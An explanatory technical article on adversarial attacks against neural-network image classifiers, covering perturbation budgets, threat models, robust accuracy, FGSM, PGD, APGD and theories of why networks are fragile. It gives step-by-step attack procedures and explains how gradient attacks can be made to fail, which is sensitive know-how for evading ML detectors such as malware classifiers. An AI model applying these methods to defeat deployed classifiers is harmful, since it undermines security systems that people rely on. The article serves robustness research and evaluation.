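# Input, parameter and gradient-step attacks on neural networks, and what their budgets mean

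## What does an attack budget consist of?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate, usually small change that makes the network produce a wrong or harmful output. The attacker may change the input, for instance by shifting the brightness of an image's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. The attacker may also change the network itself, by altering the numbers it computes with or by training it further. Researchers study these attacks for security and because ordinary testing rarely reaches a system's worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who searches for it may find it quickly.

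An attack budget limits the changes an attacker can make. Without one, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the network's new answer would reveal no fault. Calling a model robust therefore has no definite meaning without a stated budget.

The field is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks on simple spam filters to 2004 in its taxonomy. Two groups independently developed the modern, gradient-based method in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), used it to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" after fooling every image network they studied with changes that were hard to see.

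### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed number of classes. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an input x is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and its label y is the correct digit. The network f has weights θ, the numbers adjusted during training. It computes ten scores from x, called logits, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest logit.

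A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on one example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30.

The gradient of the loss L with respect to a list of numbers gives the rate at which L rises as each number increases. Since L depends on both the weights θ and the input x, it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker on the input holds θ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

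### Attacks as maximisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a maximisation over a set S of allowed changes δ:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of its largest entry, so this S lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The changed image must also remain valid, with all values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual value is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 255-step scale of a colour value.

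The attacker wants a wrong label but maximizes the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly, while the predicted label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. A network that puts more than half its probability on the correct label must predict that label, so every misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the maximum loss over S is below that value, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the input.

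An attacker can instead look for the smallest δ that causes an error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls these minimum-norm attacks and distinguishes them from fixed-budget attacks. Both kinds date from 2013, when Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and Szegedy and colleagues minimised the distance. With a perfect search the two would agree, because an input withstands a budget ε exactly when the smallest change that causes an error is larger than ε.

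The same scheme works for the weights. Leave the inputs alone, add a change ν to θ, and the problem over n examples becomes

$$\max_{\nu \in V} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta+\nu, x_i, y_i)$$

where V is the set of allowed weight changes. The sum matters. An attacker on the inputs can tailor a separate δ to each image, but a single ν has to serve for all of them. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which uses such changes during training to make networks sturdier, also explains why a single fixed ε suits weights poorly. In a network with the common ReLU units, one can multiply the weights of a layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10, and the network computes exactly what it did before. The absolute size of a weight change therefore means little by itself. The paper bounds the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights: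 ‖ν_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for layer l. The minimum-norm version carries over too, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction.

### The threat model

The allowed set is one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They consider a threat model integral to any defence, because without one no experiment could refute the defence's claim of robustness. The threat model also determines which attacks count against that claim. For example, a defence's designers might claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance) of at most 1.5. If someone then fools the model by changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the result is useful but doesn't refute the claim, because the change has an ℓ2 norm of 2.8.

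An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label t, and so lowers L(θ, x+δ, t) instead of raising the loss on the correct label y. Often only some errors help the attacker. For example, a malware author gains when a detector classifies a malicious file as harmless, but not when it classifies a harmless file as malicious.

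*Knowledge.* A white-box attacker can read the weights and compute gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no inside information and can at most send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Lack of access protects a model less than it might seem to, because a limited-knowledge attacker, as described by Biggio and colleagues, can gather similar data, train a substitute classifier on it, and compute gradients there. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

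The attacker's *capabilities* include the perturbation budget, which a single number can't always describe. In the PDF case, the attacker can add content to the file but can't feasibly remove it, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. For images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses values of ε small enough that the true label should stay the same. With a larger ε, the true label may change, so a model that changes its answer may be correct.

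Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who flip bits in a network's weights from the scope of defences against adversarial examples. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) treats such bit flips as a real threat, because faults induced in hardware can change the weights in memory. Neither position is wrong, but a result about input perturbations δ gives no assurance about weight perturbations ν.

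### Robust accuracy and ten test images

The standard measure of success for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_c f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a single δ anywhere in the allowed region that causes a wrong prediction reduces an image's contribution to 0. Checking every δ is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 settings for each, or about 10^3780 images in all. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is efficient in every case. In practice, testers run an attack and count the images that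 the network still classifies correctly.

Suppose a tester measures a network's robust accuracy on ten test images with a fixed ε. The network mislabels one image without any attack. The tester attacks the other nine, finds harmful changes for three, and reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Now suppose that two of the remaining six images also have harmful changes, which the search missed.

| Images | What the tester observes | Harmful change within ε? | In the reported score | In the true robust accuracy |
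|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong without any attack | Not needed | No | No |
| 3 | Attack succeeds | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Attack fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Attack fails | No | Yes | Yes |
| **10** | | | **60%** | **40%** |

The tester can't tell the last two groups apart. A successful attack proves that the network isn't robust on that image, because anyone can check that the network misclassifies the changed image and that the change is within ε. When an attack fails, the tester knows only that one search found no harmful change. The reported score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Further attacks can lower it but not raise it, provided the tester counts an image as lost once any attack has broken it. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no harmful change exists. If the tester could prove this for three of the surviving images, the true robust accuracy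 would lie between 30% and 60%.

The upper bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 against FGSM, a one-step attack. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and the network must then give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy could not exceed 10%. Tests that try to tailor the attack to the defence can also overestimate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such attacks. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the standard test cannot show which.

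### The size of the change and the effort of the search

The word "budget" has two uses in this literature. Scionis and colleagues use both in one paper, which has a perturbation budget ε and a query budget Q that counts passes through the model. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), "PGD budget" means the number of steps and restarts of PGD, an attack that increases the loss in many small steps. The paper's "PGD-10×5" denotes ten steps and five restarts, but the paper applies the restarts to each of two step sizes, so the attack makes ten runs per image.

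From here on, "perturbation budget" means ε, and "search effort" means steps, restarts, queries or computation. The perturbation budget defines the robustness claim, and search effort determines how thoroughly that claim has been tested.

Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST show the difference. They attacked one network, which they had trained to resist attacks, and kept ε at 0.3 throughout:

| White-box attack | Gradient steps per image | Measured accuracy |
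|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network and the claim are the same in every row, so the measured error rose from 4.4% to 10.7% only because the attacks searched harder. The remaining 89.3% is still only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The public challenge that Mądry and colleagues built around this network fixed ε but set no limit on queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) notes that one black-box attack used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, a million in total.

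Two of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend apply this distinction. When the tester raises ε, the attack should succeed more often, and at a large enough ε it should succeed every time, because a larger ε permits more changes. When the tester doubles the number of steps at the same ε, the success rate should not change. If it rises, the earlier search stopped too soon and the earlier score overstated the model's robustness.

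The number of steps does not fully describe a search. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks under the same limit on passes through the model, and scored each by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. One attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A tester who used the weaker version would have overestimated the model's robustness.

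A robustness claim can also include a limit on search effort, if the defender controls that effort. The operator of an online service can cap the queries per customer and claim robustness only up to that cap. The cap would have to be low, since NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The two kinds of budget are harder to separate in fine-tuning, where the attacker continues to train the model. Each gradient step changes the weights and continues the search, so a limit on steps restricts both the change and the effort. It does not fix the size of the change, because the attacker still chooses the size of each step.

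## Why can a small change to every input value fool a network?

Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph at once. If each value moves slightly in a suitable direction, the network's output can change far more than under random noise of the same size.

### The ℓ∞ ball

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an original image x contains every image whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. With two input values, this region would be a square with sides of length 2ε, and with 3,072 it is a hypercube with 2^3072 corners. At a corner, every value differs from the original by the full ε. The straight-line distance from x to a corner, along a diagonal, is ε√3072, about 55 times the distance moved by changing a single value by ε.

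The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets a colour value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108, about 3% of the full range in either direction. The usual budget for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255, which limits the same value to between 96 and 104. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10, but the digits stay readable because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink. An empty pixel can rise to 0.3 and a full one can fall to 0.7, so they stay on opposite sides of 0.5. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the distortion is clearly visible above 0.3.

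### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that these inputs might lie in rare pockets scattered finely through the input space, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They had suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible.

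Their argument starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, then

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Each term is largest when δ_i has the same sign as w_i and the full size ε. The attacker therefore reaches the upper limit with δ = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) has +1 in place of each positive weight and −1 in place of each negative weight.

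Suppose that a unit has 3,072 inputs, that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 8/255. The best change shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the shift is typically about √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or 0.017. Both changes move every colour value by 8 steps, but the best change has about 55 times the effect. If the score has to fall by 0.5 to change the predicted class, the best change is easily enough, while random signs would almost never be. A classifier can therefore perform well on noisy photographs and still fail under attack.

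### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a deep network is not a linear function of the input, but over a short distance a linear function approximates it:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$$

The gradient now takes the place of the weights w, and the same reasoning gives the best change under the approximation:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

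In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the network once, computes the gradient of the loss with one backward pass, moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the valid range. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the linear approximation to work because designers choose near-linear units, such as ReLUs, to make networks easier to train.

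For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x+b))), where b is a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is −y·s·w, where s is a positive number less than 1 that depends on x. The sign of the gradient is therefore −y·sign(w) at every point. The loss rises whenever y(w·x+b) falls, and FGSM lowers that quantity as far as the budget allows. So if FGSM fails to cause a misclassification, no other change within the budget can cause one.

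Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the test images wrong, and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. They also attacked a softmax classifier, which is the linear equivalent for ten classes, and maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
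|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Because CIFAR-10 was rescaled, this ε of 0.1 is not comparable with 8/255. FGSM only approximates the worst-case perturbation for the two maxout networks, so a more thorough search might have produced more errors.

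The same paper gives evidence that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than scattered pockets. As the researchers increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and its predictions stayed wrong over long, unbroken ranges of ε. Broad regions also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network agreed only 54.3% of the time with an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only near particular points.

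### Image size and the size of the weights

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the largest shift in the score as εmn, for n inputs with an average weight of size m, and concluded that having many inputs makes a model vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with n, so the shift need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

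Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made a different correction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The largest shift then grows as √n instead of n. In the example above, if the image had four times as many values, the weights would be 0.005 and the chosen change would shift the score by 1.93, up from 0.96. The effect of random signs would stay at 0.017. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same, but vulnerability rose roughly with √n.

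The two experiments are compatible because a classifier can handle copied pixels in more than one way. If it divides each original weight evenly among the copies, Σ|w| stays the same, and so does the largest possible shift. The support vector machine's results fit this pattern, whereas ordinary training left the convolutional networks with larger gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that training on attacked images weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. Many inputs therefore make a large shift possible, but whether it occurs depends on the weights that training produces.

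Tanay and Griffin suggested why training might produce such weights. Images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary and still be accurate, but the tilt can bring it very close to every image. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, where x₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the class and x₂ never exceeds 0.001 in size. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ both classify all the data correctly. An attacker has to change x₁ by 1 to defeat the first score, but can defeat the second by changing both inputs by about 0.01. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt and made the classifier harder to fool.

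### Fragile features that predict the class

In the tilting example, x₂ contains no information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the fragile directions in real images often do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed change to each image:

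$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards a network for using it anyway, because it lowers the loss.

To test this, they took each training image, chose a target class, and made a small change that led an ordinary network to predict the target. They then labelled the image as the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. When the targets were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%.

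A second version used a fixed target for each class, so every cat might be labelled "dog", for instance. A network that learned the visible shapes from this dataset would call real cats dogs and do worse than guessing, but the new network reached 43.7% accuracy. The small changes must therefore have contained real information about their target classes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they exploit meaningless quirks of one network.

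This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network cannot learn the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because they were extracted from supervised models.

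Some of this sensitivity exists before a network has learned any features from data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth is present at the start of training, when the weights are still random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) later studied convolutional networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that small changes are enough to alter the output of most convolutional networks. An untrained network has no accuracy to lose, so these results concern only how easily its output changes. After training, the data still matter a great deal. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network used, ordinary training on them produced a network with substantial robustness.

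### Features that share dimensions

Researchers have recently looked for a cause in how networks represent features internally. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may have to represent thousands of features, so their directions can't all be at right angles. This is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature slightly changes the reading for others. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.2 changes the target's reading by 1. Normal images rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but an attacker can make one that does. The small changes add up as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

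Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct class after any change to the input. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, they could predict the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The account also predicts when attacks transfer between networks: 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

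The results for real images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. When they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of successful attacks well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network was only 58.7% accurate without an attack. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

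In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition led to more vulnerability, and that training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They also measured superposition indirectly, by how well a second model could reconstruct the network's internal activity. Their evidence makes superposition a plausible contributor in real networks but cannot show how much it contributes.

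### The size of a network's classes

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a network's classes take up too much of the input space. They collected inputs that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence, and estimated in how many directions those inputs varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the "cat" region nearly fills the space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

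It is less clear whether a high measured dimension causes fragility or results from it. The researchers found their inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence was high. In a fragile network a tiny change is enough, so the final inputs keep almost all the variation of the noise, which could explain the high dimension. No explanation has replaced the others so far. In July 2026, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still listed local linearity, non-robust features and the geometry of decision boundaries as candidates, and added another based on the directions that a layer's weights amplify least.

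### How far the linear approximation holds

FGSM measures the gradient only at the original image, so it relies on the loss being close to linear across the whole budget. This seems roughly true for small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them using many-step searches with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient almost determined how vulnerable it was, regardless of the training method.

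That budget is only about a sixth of 8/255, and the approximation gets worse over longer distances. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The sixteenfold increase in ε barely helped the attack, even though the larger cube contains every image in the smaller one and vastly more. Salvatore and colleagues object to the linear explanation on similar grounds. If the loss were linear throughout the cube, FGSM would find the best change in one step, and attacks that take many steps would gain nothing over it.

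## How do multi-step gradient attacks search the allowed region?

In a multi-step attack, the attacker takes smaller steps than in FGSM and recomputes the gradient after each one to adjust the direction. This can lower accuracy much more than FGSM does with the same perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under a 20-step attack.

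### Projected gradient descent

The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker actually climbs the loss, but this is the same as descending its negative, hence the name. For an image x with label y, the attack goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input value, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
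3. Move every value by a fixed step size α, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value to within ε of its original, and again to the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second line for the chosen number of steps.
6. Restart the whole search from a new random point as often as the search effort allows. The image counts as lost if any run produces a misclassification.

As a formula, one step is

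$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

where Π stands for the projection in the fourth line, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is easy, because each value has its own limits. An MNIST pixel that starts at 0.9 may range from 0.6 to 1 when ε is 0.3, whatever the other pixels do. Each step is in effect a small FGSM attack with α in place of ε. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to set: every value moves by exactly α, however steep or flat the loss is. A step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

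Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had earlier introduced PGD without the random start as a refinement of FGSM, and it became known as the basic iterative method (BIM). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as superior to FGSM. A small example shows why the random start matters.

### A search with two inputs

Suppose an image has only two values, and the attacker may change each by at most 1. The allowed changes then form a square, with δ₁ and δ₂ both between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

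$$L=\delta_1+\delta_2-3\delta_1\delta_2$$

The loss rises with δ₁ at a rate of 1 − 3δ₂, and with δ₂ at a rate of 1 − 3δ₁. At the centre both rates are 1, so an FGSM step lands at the corner (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2 there, but the actual loss is −1. This is lower than the loss of 0 at the centre, so the attack has improved the network's answer.

PGD from the centre with α = 0.25 avoids that corner but still fails. The first two steps lead to (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). At the second point both rates are −0.5, so the next step returns to (0.25, 0.25), where both rates are positive. The search then alternates between these two points forever, with a loss of 0.31 at one and 0.25 at the other.

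A start at (0.1, −0.1) ends very differently:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss | Next direction for δ₁, δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.03 | up, up |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.34 | up, down |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.68 | up, down |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 1.39 | up, down |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 2.20 | up, down |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.85 | 2.70 | up, down |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 | |

Clipping holds δ₁ at 1 from the fourth step onwards. The search ends at (1, −1), where the loss is 3, the highest in the square. The corner (−1, 1) has the same loss, and PGD reaches it when it starts from (−0.1, 0.1).

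The start at the centre fails because the two coordinates are equal there and receive the same gradient, so they stay equal at every step. The search therefore never leaves the diagonal, where the loss cannot exceed 1/3. A smaller step size would not help. Random starts almost never lie exactly on the diagonal, but with α = 0.25 about 12% of them still end in the same kind of oscillation, because their coordinates start too close together for such a coarse step to separate. The attacker can lower the failure rate to about 1.4% with a second random start, or to about 1.2% with steps a tenth as large, which requires roughly ten times as many steps.

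### How far the steps must reach

The step size α and the number of steps limit how far a search can travel. After a random start, an input value may be at one edge of its allowed range while the most harmful setting is at the other edge, 2ε away. If α times the number of steps is less than 2ε, some values can't reach their most harmful setting even when every step goes in the right direction.

In some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. These cover 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the whole ball and still move along its boundary. With ε = 8/255, each step changes a colour value by 0.2 on the 0–255 scale.

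Other settings are common. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) ran BIM with steps of 0.15ε, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε with three random starts to measure robustness. Expressed as multiples of ε, the distances compare as follows:

| Attack | Step size | Steps | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.033ε | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, as used in training | 0.25ε | 7 | 1.75ε |
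| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, MNIST | 0.05ε | 40 | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, 100-step rule | 0.025ε | 100 | 2.5ε |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, BIM | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.25ε | 20 | 5ε |

The two shortest searches can't move a value the full 2ε, but most values don't need to move that far. Most MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction, so their allowed range is ε wide instead of 2ε. In the seven-step CIFAR-10 attack, a value can fail to reach one end of its range only if it starts in the eighth furthest from that end. BIM starts at the centre of the ball, so each value needs to move at most ε.

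Once the steps reach far enough, adding more can achieve little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on several robust networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps. It kept improving for longer only with very small steps, which did not end up with better results. Croce and Hein therefore call the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A large fixed step lets the attacker explore widely but not settle on a peak in the loss, as in the oscillation above, while a small one leads the attacker up whichever peak is nearby.

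### Momentum and automatic step sizes

One remedy for oscillation is momentum, which makes each step depend partly on earlier gradients. In the momentum version of BIM, the attacker keeps a running total g and moves along its sign:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The number μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps one steep point from dominating the total. Contributions largely cancel for an input value whose gradient keeps changing sign and build up when the gradient is consistent.

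A multi-step attack makes little progress if its steps reverse each other. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) makes this precise for PGD with an ℓ2 budget, where progress depends on both the length of the steps and how well successive steps align. A network can therefore make a short PGD attack less effective by causing its steps to point in conflicting directions, but a different search may still find a harmful change.

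Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) combines momentum with a step size that adjusts itself. The attacker sets only the total number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the ball at once, and the algorithm reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of two things has happened since the last one:

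- fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss;
- neither the step size nor the best loss found so far has changed.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it resumes from the best point found so far. A run therefore explores broadly at first and ends by searching finely around its best candidate. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat all six on 32 networks. Most of the networks on which a fixed-step version beat APGD had misleading gradients, and the crude step size of 2ε worked best on those. On average, APGD lowered accuracy only slightly further than the best fixed-step version, to 54.00% rather than 54.84%, and changing the loss made a bigger difference.

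### What the attacker maximises

A misclassification requires some wrong label to have a higher logit than the correct one. Cross-entropy measures this indirectly, through probabilities. If z_i is the logit of label i and p_i its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\right)$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its size wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and PGD doesn't change a value whose gradient is zero.

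If the correct logit exceeds its nearest rival by 12, the rival's probability is about 0.000006, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Multiplying all the network's logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gap grows to 120 and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁵², which is too small to represent. PGD then fails, even though the network is no more robust than before.

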